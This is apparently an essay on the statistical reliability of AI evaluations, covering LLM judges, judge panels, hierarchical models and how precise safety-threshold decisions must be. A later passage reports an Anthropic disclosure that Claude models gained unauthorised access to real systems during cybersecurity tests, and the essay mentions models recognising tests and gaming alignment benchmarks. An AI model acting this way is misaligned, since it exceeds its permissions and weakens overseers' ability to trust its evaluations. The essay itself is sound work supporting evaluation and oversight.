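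In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two OpenAI models scored the same answers 50 times. The ICC of a single score was 0.575 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.774 for GPT-4.1-mini. By the Spearman-Brown formula, reaching 0.9 would take an average of seven scores per answer from GPT-4o-mini or three from GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-4o-mini would therefore be cheaper only if each of its scores cost less than three sevenths of the price of a GPT-4.1-mini score.

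The formula assumes that all repetitions are equally reliable and that their errors are independent. Averaging therefore doesn't remove a judge's severity, which is shared across repetitions. Likewise, pooling SAE features across seeds and certifying circuits over resampled prompts remove only what varies between runs.

The formula comes from classical test theory, which describes each score as a true value plus one random error. This describes an LLM judge poorly, because any mistake the judge repeats becomes part of the "true" value. Zhu found that this can make a judge look more consistent even when it makes no fewer mistakes. If Claude Haiku 4.5's errors on the science checklists had been independent, its KR-20 would have averaged 0.47. It was actually 0.52, because the errors clustered by question and within responses.

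### Separating the sources of error

Generalizability theory replaces the single error term with a variance component for each source of error. When an evaluator ranks AI systems, three components matter. The system-by-item component is large if systems do unusually well or badly on particular items. The system-by-judge component is large if judges favour particular systems. The residual covers everything else, including random variation between runs. With $n_i$ items and $n_j$ judges, the reliability of the ranking is

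$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{si}^2}{n_i} + \dfrac{\sigma_{sj}^2}{n_j} + \dfrac{\sigma_e^2}{n_i n_j}}$$

where $\sigma_s^2$ is the variance between systems. A judge who is equally strict with every system adds no error here, because the ranking stays the same. That strictness would matter if the evaluator compared the scores with a fixed pass mark.

Suppose the variances are 16 between systems, 100 for system by item, 4 for system by judge and 200 for the residual.

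| Items | Judges | Error variance | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 + 4 + 2 = 7 | 0.70 |
| 400 | 1 | 0.25 + 4 + 0.5 = 4.75 | 0.77 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 4 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 4 | 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5 | 0.86 |

Adding items does not shrink the system-by-judge component, so it limits reliability even though it is much smaller than the other two. With one judge, reliability cannot exceed 16 / (16 + 4), or 0.80. Using four judges with 100 items is more reliable than using one judge with 400 items. Both designs need 400 judgments per system, but the four-judge design needs only a quarter as many responses from each system.

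An evaluator can estimate a component of variance only by varying its source. With a single judge, for example, the evaluator cannot separate the judge's preference for some systems from real differences between the systems.

### How high the ceiling is in practice

In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) measured this ceiling with about 350,000 judgments. Nine LLM judges scored each response three times on a scale from 0 to 5. The responses came from 42 systems (14 models with three prompt set-ups each). The items came from MT-Bench, two other public benchmarks, and a set that Anand selected because systems scored very differently on it.

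The nine judges included a deliberately weak model, an outdated one and a duplicate of another judge, so the table also gives results for the other six. "Judges needed" is the number of judges that would bring reliability to 0.8 with 30 items and three runs.

| Items | Ceiling for one judge (all nine) | Judges needed | Ceiling for one judge (current six) | Judges needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 25 | 0.798 | 5 |
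| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 7 | 0.829 | 3 |
| Selected set | 0.746 | 2 | 0.929 | 1 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 2 | 0.918 | 1 |

When the analysis includes all nine judges, a single judge's reliability would not reach 0.8 on any of the four sets, however many items were added. With just the six current judges, MT-Bench is the only set that remains below 0.8. A benchmark's reliability figure therefore means little unless the evaluator also names the judges.

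The figures also depend on how much the systems differ. These 42 range from 2024 models to 2026 frontier models. When Anand kept only ten frontier models, the share of MT-Bench score variance due to real differences between systems fell from 4.5% to 2.8%, so telling close competitors apart is harder than the table suggests.

Anand also calculated the best way to divide a fixed number of judge calls between items and judges. On MT-Bench, the best split was 30 items and four judges for 120 calls per system, and 108 items and ten judges for 1,080 calls. Running the same judge twice on the same response was never worthwhile, because adding a judge or an item averages out random variation and also reduces the error from differences between judges or between items.

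Agent benchmarks have a similar ceiling, set by the scaffold instead of the judge. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 22 benchmarks. On nine, rankings of complete systems (a model with a particular scaffold) had reliabilities of 0.935 to 0.994, but rankings of the underlying models had reliabilities of only 0.148 to 0.841. Adding unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.097, and on the web-browsing benchmark Online-Mind2Web only from 0.148 to 0.153. These projections are rough because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds.

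Spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks instead of one would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. Running all nine in full costs more than $47,000. Hardy and colleagues estimate that an even split of tasks would give comparable reliability for about $19,000, and that about 14 tasks per benchmark would give a reliability of 0.71 for $8,144.

### Panels of judges and rotation

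Additional judges help less when they make the same mistakes. If the errors of $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, the panel carries as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\rho}$$

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine LLMs from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority of 100 human labels per item. The errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / 4.13, or 2.18. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only about 2.6.

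The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. On two related datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, although an evaluator would need human labels to identify that judge. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

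Judges from different companies still tend to make the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average error correlation of 0.56 between GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses, which made the three equivalent to 1.41 independent judges. A mixed panel of six frontier models and five small open ones was equivalent to 3.83. But its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models, because the small models were less accurate. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel was right more often, at 71.3% against 68.0%.

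Treating correlated votes as independent can also produce false findings. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, a test that counted every vote separately found a significant difference between two sets of responses, but a test that counted each pair of responses once did not.

An evaluator limited to one judge call per response can still use several judges by rotating them. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) assigns judges in turn, so that each scores an equal share of the responses. If one judge scores a system 6 points too high, another 6 points too low and a third correctly, equal shares make these errors cancel. Random assignment leaves the shares somewhat unequal, so the errors don't fully cancel. With a single judge, all of that judge's bias remains.

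In the test, five models answered the 80 MT-Bench questions and also served as judges. The table shows how often each method, with five judge calls per question, ranked a different model first than the full set of scores did.

| Assignment of judges | Different top model |
|---|---|
| One judge scores everything | 51.3% |
| A random judge for each response | 32.8% |
| All five judges score one response per question | 27.2% |
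| Five judges take turns on five responses per question | 20.0% |

Compared with random assignment, rotation reduced score variance by about 27 to 40% for the same number of responses and judge calls. Its advantage over having all five judges score one response is less clear, because rotation used five responses per question and the comparison counts only the judging, not the generation of those responses. Rotation cancels each judge's average bias towards a system, but not judges' reactions to particular questions or any bias that all five share.

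### Comparing systems on the same items

Testing two systems on the same items removes the effect of item difficulty from the comparison at no extra cost. Suppose the items in the earlier example also differ in difficulty, with a variance of 900. If each system gets its own 100 items, difficulty adds 900 / 100 = 9 to each score's error variance, raising it from 7 to 16. The smallest difference one judge could detect with 95% confidence is then $1.96\sqrt{2 \times 16}$, or 11.1 points. With shared items, it is $1.96\sqrt{2 \times 7}$, or 7.3 points. To benefit, the evaluator must analyse the differences item by item, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends. Shared items do not remove errors that affect the two systems differently, such as a judge's preference for one of them.

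A judge can also compare two responses directly instead of scoring each one. Anand had four judges compare 12 systems' responses with those of GPT-4o-mini. The judges disagreed much less about which systems were better, and the ceiling for a single judge was 0.986 (95% interval 0.934 to 1.000). But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its response came first. Showing each pair in both orders cancels the average effect of position but doubles the number of calls.

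Small differences can be undetectable even when the ceiling is high. With one judge and 500 items, two systems' win rates would have to differ by about 10 points for the difference to be detectable, but the median improvement in 53 published comparisons was 7 points.

### Clearer rubrics, training and adjudication

A clearer rubric reduces disagreement about what a score means. Anand replaced a general 0-to-5 rubric for MT-Bench with the benchmark's own instructions, a 1-to-10 scale and reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding. On the same prompts, systems and judges, the ceiling for one judge rose from 0.623 to 0.798, and the number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 fell from 18 to 3. Anand made all three changes at once, so the experiment does not show which one helped. The number of calls stayed the same, but the longer prompts led one judge to return so many empty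 answers that Anand dropped it.

Under the better instructions, two judges with 30 items reach a reliability of 0.75, the same as one judge with 77 items. Three judges reach 0.78, the same as one judge with 209 items. Multiple judges can reach 0.80, but a single judge cannot, however many items it has.

Correct labels can show which parts of a rubric need work and whether a judge's scores are too high. More runs would not show either. In Zhu's test, five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the judge's 85 errors. The judge marked 10.4% of missing claims as present and 0.1% of present claims as missing, so its total scores were too high.

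Training reduces misunderstandings among human raters, as a clearer rubric does for LLM judges, but it doesn't make a difficult judgment easy. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026) used classroom ratings from 63 specialists in mathematics teaching and 19 other raters. All of them had to pass a certification and recalibrate regularly, but their agreement was still low.

Adjudication, in which another person resolves disagreements, can correct an error that averaging would keep. Anand had two language models check whether published papers reported repeating their evaluation. One model classified 15% of the papers as doing so and the other 29%, with a kappa of 0.47. A person who checked 30 of the papers without seeing the models' answers disagreed with the first model only once. The second model was wrong, and averaging the two results would have preserved half of its error. When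 raters hold different views, however, adjudication replaces their views with the adjudicator's and hides the disagreement.

Human labels are expensive, so evaluators must choose what to label. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) examined whether cited passages supported AI-written answers. Each sentence could cite up to 20 passages, and trained judges could not read them all. The organisers checked only the first passage cited for each sentence so that they could cover more topics. This reduced the error from the choice of topics but left the other citations unchecked.

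Labels from one rater are less informative than the same number from different people, because a strict rater is strict on every item. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that accounting for this raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100 for one dataset and from 9 to 20 for another.

### Hierarchical models

A hierarchical model improves estimates for small groups by using data from similar groups. Suppose an agent solves 4 of 5 tasks in one category and about half of the tasks in most others. If the other categories carry as much weight as ten tasks with five successes, the estimate becomes (4 + 5) / (5 + 10), or 60%, instead of 80%. With 80 successes in 100 tasks, the same calculation gives 77%, because the other categories have less weight relative to the larger sample.

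The UK AI Security Institute offers free software for fitting hierarchical models, described in *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025). It is designed for costly evaluations with several levels, such as repeated runs of tasks that are grouped into categories. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared hierarchical models with the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of related results. On an agent benchmark, the hierarchical models' estimates of how much reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the bootstrap's.

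The models can also reduce the number of samples needed by showing where more data would help most. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) uses current uncertainty to choose the next prompt, and needed fewer samples than testing all prompts equally. *Skewed Score* (2025) extends the approach to judges by estimating their biases together with the systems' performance, but demonstrates it only on simulated data.

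Borrowing information across categories can hide an important exception. If an AI model is dangerous in one rare category, a hierarchical model will pull the estimate for that category towards the safer average until the evaluator collects enough data. Hardy and colleagues point out that a hierarchical model will produce an estimate even for groups of systems that aren't linked by any shared test, but that estimate reflects the analyst's assumptions.

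### Fixed settings and shared mistakes

Fixing the model version, prompt and temperature removes uninformative variation, such as changes caused by an unannounced update to the judge model, but it does not make every verdict repeatable. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had a fixed version of GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts at temperature 0. Repeating the evaluation moved the overall score by about one point but changed the verdict (win, tie or loss) on 21.2% of prompts.

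When the judge returned only a verdict, without reasoning first, the share of changed outcomes fell to 5.6%. But the score also fell by about 4 points, and ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%. The verdicts were more repeatable partly because the judge rated far more answers equal. Stored responses can also inflate repeatability. In Anand's study, 99.8% of the repeated calls at first returned a stored copy of the earlier response, which made every judge look perfectly consistent.

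Standardizing a procedure across research teams can also make reliability look higher than it is. In the earlier example with 100 items and one judge, reliability was 0.70. If every team uses that judge, its biases toward particular systems are the same for all teams, so they count as signal instead of error. Apparent reliability rises to (16 + 4) / (16 + 4 + 1 + 2), or 0.87, although no score has changed.

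Using several judges does not help if they share a mistake. Hardy and Kim had 16 LLMs rate transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons. The models agreed with one another more than with expert raters. Keeping only the ratings on which three models agreed often made the ratings a worse guide to which classes learned more, although the measure of learning is noisy.

Anand found a similar pattern for summaries. Increasing the panel from one judge to nine and the number of items from 10 to 50 raised reliability from 0.711 to 0.959. The rank correlation with expert ratings rose less, from 0.596 to 0.710, and the last few increases in panel size and item count did not improve it.

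### Reporting all defensible settings

A multiverse analysis tests one hypothesis across all the data-processing and statistical methods that researchers consider justifiable (*IPMAN*, 2026). Researchers run every combination of these choices and report the whole range of results, instead of standardizing one choice. This shows how far the conclusion depends on the analyst and prevents a team from publishing only the most favourable version, but it does not reduce error. Mahale's study of circuits is an example of this method.

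*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) found that AI agents can produce such a collection of analyses far more cheaply than human teams. The agents also make it easier to run many analyses and report only the one with the preferred result, so the paper recommends disclosing the exact prompts. A very large multiverse is also hard to interpret. *IPMAN* discusses one with 3.6 billion specifications and argues that the usual charts don't show how the results depend on particular choices.

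Yorke's study used eight set-ups and 17,000 judge calls, and only 26.4% of the prompts had the same outcome in every run. A smaller version is feasible for most evaluations. Yorke recommends choosing a few plausible alternative set-ups in advance and running each twice, so that readers can separate the effect of a different set-up from ordinary variation between runs.

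## How reliable must a measurement be before a safety decision rests on it?

The reliability a measurement needs depends on the decision. A noisy test can be good enough when a model is far from a danger threshold or when someone will check the result again. When a model is close to the threshold, the test may need to be more precise than any customary reliability cutoff requires. Most of those cutoffs come from research where no safety decision depended on the result.

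### Where the customary cutoffs come from

Landis and Koch never proposed "substantial" or any other of their labels as a minimum for a particular use.

Krippendorff's cutoffs of 0.8 and 0.667 come from a 1969 study of violence on television, which used them to keep badly coded variables out of the results. In his textbook, Krippendorff warns that the standard has to be far higher when lives depend on the results.

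Jum Nunnally's textbook *Psychometric Theory* comes closest to basing the required reliability on the decision being made. The 1978 edition accepts 0.7 in early research and 0.8 in basic research that compares groups, but requires at least 0.9, and preferably 0.95, for decisions about individuals. Nunnally's example is a school that places children with an IQ below 70 in special classes. IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15, so a reliability of 0.9 leaves a typical error of 4.7 points. A child whose true IQ is 75 would then score below 70 about 15% of the time, compared with about 7% at a reliability of 0.95.

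A release decision concerns one model, so it is more like the school's decision than a comparison of groups. But AI researchers tend to adopt the lower thresholds. For example, Choi and colleagues require a reliability of 0.7 from an LLM judge, which is Nunnally's minimum for early research.

### Two proposals for interpretability

Méloux and colleagues suggest that a circuit should have a mean Jaccard index above 0.8 across at least 100 resamplings of the prompts. A circuit that falls below this needs a caveat about its reliability. They call the threshold tentative and want the field to develop better-founded ones.

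The proposal is stricter than Krippendorff's, although both set the threshold at 0.8. Two circuits of equal size with a Jaccard index of 0.8 share 89% of their edges. If each analysis is treated as a rater who labels every edge "in" or "out", kappa is about 0.89, as long as the circuits are small compared with the model. A kappa of 0.8 corresponds to a Jaccard index of only 0.67.

The index can still mislead. A circuit can fail because only its marginal edges change, and very small or very large circuits can pass easily for the reasons described earlier. Resampling prompts also does not vary the analyst's settings, which produced the contradictory descriptions in Mahale's study.

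Mahale proposes a "filability" criterion that does cover the settings. The analyst lists every setting that a competent colleague could defend, with a citation for each, runs the combinations and converts each circuit into a claim with a fixed, published program, as in the study described earlier. If $N$ combinations yield a claim and $n_c$ of them yield claim $c$, the evidence is fit for a regulatory filing at tolerance $\alpha$ when

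$$\pi^* = \max_c \frac{n_c}{N} \ge 1-\alpha$$

The regulator only has to decide whether enough of the settings lead to the same claim, not which settings are right. On GPT-2 small, 41.1% of the analyses led to the most common claim, while Mahale's three tolerances required 80%, 90% and 95%. Simpler claims did better but still failed all three. The simplest version allowed only two possible statements, and 72.9% of the analyses led to the more common one.

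Even the 80% requirement is lenient for an auditor who repeats an analysis once. Two random analyses would both support the main claim with probability 0.8² = 0.64 and would agree on a different claim with probability at most 0.2² = 0.04, so they would disagree about a third of the time. Under the 95% requirement, they would disagree just under 10% of the time.

The share also depends on which settings the analyst lists, because each combination counts as one vote. Suppose three of four metrics point to early layers and one points to late layers. The main claim has 75% of the votes and fails at the loosest tolerance. If the analyst adds two close variants of the agreeing metrics, the claim has five of six votes (83%) and passes. Someone other than the developer should therefore draw up the list before any results exist.

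### Working backwards from a threshold

Neither proposal gives the chance of a wrong decision. For a numerical score, an evaluator can calculate that chance directly.

Suppose an evaluation measures a dangerous capability, and a developer has promised to hold back any model above a certain score. The scores of the models tested so far have a standard deviation of 10 points and a reliability $\rho$ of 0.91. The standard error of measurement is

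$$\mathrm{SEM} = \mathrm{SD}\sqrt{1-\rho} = 10\sqrt{0.09} = 3$$

If the errors are normally distributed and independent, a model whose true level is $d$ points above the threshold scores below it with probability

$$P(\text{miss}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{d\sqrt{n}}{\mathrm{SEM}}\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of runs in the average and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a model 3 points above the threshold, a single run misses the danger 16% of the time and an average of four runs 2.3% of the time. The test meets Nunnally's minimum for decisions about individuals, yet a single run would clear about one in six such models.

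The developer must also decide in advance how to combine the runs. If one passing result out of four were enough for release, the chance of wrongly releasing the model would be 1 − 0.84⁴, or about 50%, instead of 2.3%.

The next table reverses the calculation. For the same group of models, it gives the reliability a single run would need to keep misses at 5% or 1%, and the number of runs of the existing test that would achieve the same result.

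| True distance above threshold | Reliability for 5% misses | Runs | Reliability for 1% misses | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.996 | 25 | 0.998 | 49 |
| 3 points | 0.965 | 3 | 0.982 | 6 |
| 6 points | 0.872 | 1 | 0.932 | 2 |
| 10 points | 0.711 | 1 | 0.831 | 1 |

A fixed reliability cutoff of 0.8 would reject some tests good enough to catch a model 10 points above the threshold, and accept others much too noisy to catch one 3 points above it. The developer does not know how far the model really is from the threshold, so it has to choose the smallest excess it is unwilling to miss. That choice depends on how much harm the excess could do, which the developer cannot determine from statistics.

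Reliability also depends on how much the tested models differ, so it is better to state the requirement in points. A rule such as "a standard error of at most 1.8 points" gives the same protection for any group of models.

Zhu found a related problem with the dependability index, a reliability statistic designed for tests with a pass mark. On the short science answers described earlier, Claude Haiku 4.5's pass-or-fail decisions matched the correct ones 90 to 96% of the time, depending on the pass mark, but Haiku's index was only 0.52 to 0.74. The index for the correct labels was 0.54 to 0.68, so a cutoff of 0.8 would have rejected a judge that never made a mistake.

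### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

Releasing a dangerous model is usually worse than delaying a harmless one. A developer can allow for this by acting on scores somewhat below the threshold. If a miss costs $R$ times as much as a false alarm, the developer should hold a model back whenever the probability that it is truly above the threshold exceeds $1/(1+R)$. When true levels just above and just below the threshold $T$ are equally common, that means holding back every model that scores above

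$$x^* = T - \mathrm{SEM}\times\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{R}{1+R}\right)$$

The table applies this rule to two models, one truly 3 points above the threshold and one truly 3 points below it.

| Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Runs | Alarm line | Dangerous model missed | Harmless model held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | At the threshold | 16% | 16% |
| 1 | 4 | At the threshold | 2.3% | 2.3% |
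| 9 | 1 | 3.8 points below | 1.1% | 61% |
| 9 | 4 | 1.9 points below | 0.05% | 24% |
| 99 | 1 | 7.0 points below | 0.04% | 91% |
| 99 | 4 | 3.5 points below | Under 0.01% | 63% |

With a cautious alarm line, noise mainly causes false alarms. If the line is set by counting a missed dangerous model as nine times as bad as a false alarm, a single run catches nearly all models like the dangerous one but also holds back 61% of those like the harmless one. Averaging four runs reduces the false alarms to 24%, so the extra runs are worthwhile if they cost less than the delays they prevent.

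The line's position depends on the assumption that dangerous and harmless models are equally common near the threshold. If dangerous models are much rarer, a high score is more likely to be an error and the line should be higher. Their rarity is hard to estimate for a new kind of capability because there are few earlier models to count.

### Hypotheses, closer looks and releases

A researcher who uses an SAE to suggest explanations can accept low reliability, because the researcher tests each suggestion separately. If 30% of the suggestions hold up and each test takes an hour, finding one that holds up takes a little over three hours on average. But if the SAE doesn't suggest a feature, the researcher can't treat that as evidence that the model lacks it, since an SAE trained with another seed might have suggested it.

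A tool that flags cases for closer review can raise many false alarms as long as it misses few real problems. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a scan of about 141,000 transcripts had found three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search overlooked another set of transcripts in which models had internet access, and that this set contained a fourth incident. Anthropic noticed them in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models.

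Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. It first searched them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million (1.9%) for Claude to review. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity.

The first stage flagged more than two million transcripts for every incident. That was acceptable because each false alarm led only to one more automated review. The share of real incidents that the whole scan catches matters more, and four cases are too few to estimate it well. If the scan caught each incident independently with a probability of 47%, it would still find all four about 5% of the time, so the data are consistent with a detection rate of around one half. The true uncertainty is larger, because incidents that someone has already found are probably easier to find again.

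When a measurement is used to justify releasing a model, there may be no later check to catch its errors before the model reaches users. The evaluator needs a low chance of missing the smallest excess over the safety limit that matters. Calculating that chance has to account for errors from the choice of tasks, judges and prompts as well as from random sampling. Showing that a behaviour is rare also takes many trials. If a model never misbehaves in 300 independent runs, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as 1%.

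Pre-release assessments combine several kinds of evidence. METR (2026) made a preliminary assessment of how well Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research. It relied mainly on background information about earlier models and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR also ran a small number of its own tests during ten working days of access. Noise in individual benchmarks matters little across 212 scores, but a flaw in the company's testing set-up could affect many of them at once. Tests by an outside team are a better check on that kind of error than more scores from the company.

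### What official guidance and company frameworks ask for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published statistical guidance on benchmarks in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). The guidance separates accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider range of similar questions, as Zhou and colleagues did for programming problems. NIST's summary, *New Report*, says two models can differ significantly on the benchmark's questions but not on the wider range. The summary tells evaluators to choose which accuracy they mean and calculate its uncertainty accordingly, but it names no minimum reliability.

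If the threshold refers to the capability in general, the choice of questions is also a source of error. Suppose this error has a standard deviation of 3 points, the same as the random variation between runs. A single run then misses the model 3 points above the threshold 24% of the time, instead of 16%. Averaging four runs on the same questions only lowers this to 19%.

Other NIST work is at an earlier stage. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes a NIST draft that offers voluntary practices for setting objectives, running tests and reporting results in automated benchmark evaluations. NIST's report on ARIA, a pilot programme for evaluating AI applications, lists capturing and propagating measurement uncertainty as still in progress.

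The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI commits signatories that provide the most capable models to evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. It defines reproducibility as consistent results with the same inputs, computer code and conditions. An evaluation could meet that definition and still give a different result if the judge or wording changed. These signatories must also leave a safety margin for uncertainty when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, but the code of practice gives no formula for the margin's size.

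Developers' frameworks also use margins. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, automated evaluations are a first filter, and a score above a preset level can lead to a deeper investigation. Google DeepMind's framework sets alert thresholds intended to trigger before a model reaches a dangerous capability. These thresholds work like the alarm line in the calculation above, but neither framework bases its margin on measured error.

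Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) expresses its central claims as verbal probabilities. For example, it calls unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment "very unlikely". Such phrases make its overall judgment easy to read, but two readers can attach quite different numbers to the same phrase. One of the limitations the report lists is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

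METR's review of Anthropic's risk report shows why repeatability alone would not be enough to support a safety decision. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that catastrophic risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But they found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Neither repeating the assessment nor calculating a threshold from its repeatability would reveal that weakness.

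The calculation also needs a meaningful scale and threshold. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. It is also hard to tell whether training has just taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks. Until researchers settle what such a score measures, nobody can say how many points a model is from a dangerous score, even if they know the standard error exactly.

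### An estimate of 1.97 and a threshold of 2

A dispute over another part of Anthropic's August report shows how a small error can matter near a threshold. The question was whether AI had doubled the pace of the company's AI development. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the public version reported a significant speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

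With an estimate of 1.97, Anthropic would have needed a standard error below 0.02, or less than 1% of the estimate, to be 95% confident that the true factor was below 2. With a standard error of 0.1, the probability that the true factor was above 2 would be about 38%, if values on either side were equally likely beforehand. Few measurements of research productivity could be precise enough to safely conclude from such an estimate that the factor had "not yet" reached 2.

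In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Repeating the same measurements might not have settled this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, leaving researchers at both organisations significantly uncertain. By the reasoning in the cost table, a developer should then act as though its models had crossed the threshold if a false alarm would be much less damaging than a miss.

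### Whether a high bar would do harm

A strict reliability requirement could lead developers to discard useful tools, especially when it applies to the wrong quantity. For example, a company that demanded repeatable weights from its probes could reject a good detector. It should instead check the detection rate on the kinds of text it expects. Demanding more precision also leaves less budget for other tests. In the example above, catching a 1-point excess with 99% probability takes 49 runs, and that budget might be better spent testing for a danger that nobody has checked.

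Requiring high reliability can also favour narrow measurements, which are easier to repeat. In an example from NIST's guidance, a group of LLMs averaged about 83% on two tasks, one about reading simple tables and one about judging whether logical arguments are valid. The models answered each table question more consistently than each logic question. An evaluator who kept only the most repeatable tasks would keep the table task, although its consistency is no evidence that it tests reasoning better. Mahale's criterion has the same weakness, since every analysis would support a claim as uninformative as "some components take part".

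This objection is persuasive against any rule that rewards reliability alone. It is weaker against a limit on wrong decisions, because a narrow test that misses dangerous models exceeds that limit however repeatable it is. But measuring wrong decisions requires models or outputs whose true status is known, and there may be very few of these for rare or hidden behaviours.

Bias can be a bigger problem than noise. Suppose a judge scores 4 points too low on average. A model that is truly 3 points above the threshold then averages 1 point below it. A single run misses the danger 63% of the time and an average of four runs misses it 75% of the time, so repeating the measurement makes the decision worse.

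METR's "time horizon" for a model describes how long the tasks it can complete would take a skilled person. METR's analysis treats those human times as exact. In a reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that including their uncertainty widens the confidence intervals for time horizons by 14%. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis also found that taking failed human attempts into account raises the horizons by 28 to 47%.

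The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A constant error in the human times shifts all the horizons together without changing their growth rate, so a safety policy based on the growth rate would be less affected by this error than one that sets a limit in hours. The growth-based policy would still be affected if METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, a bias that ErnestScribbler could not test for without more data.
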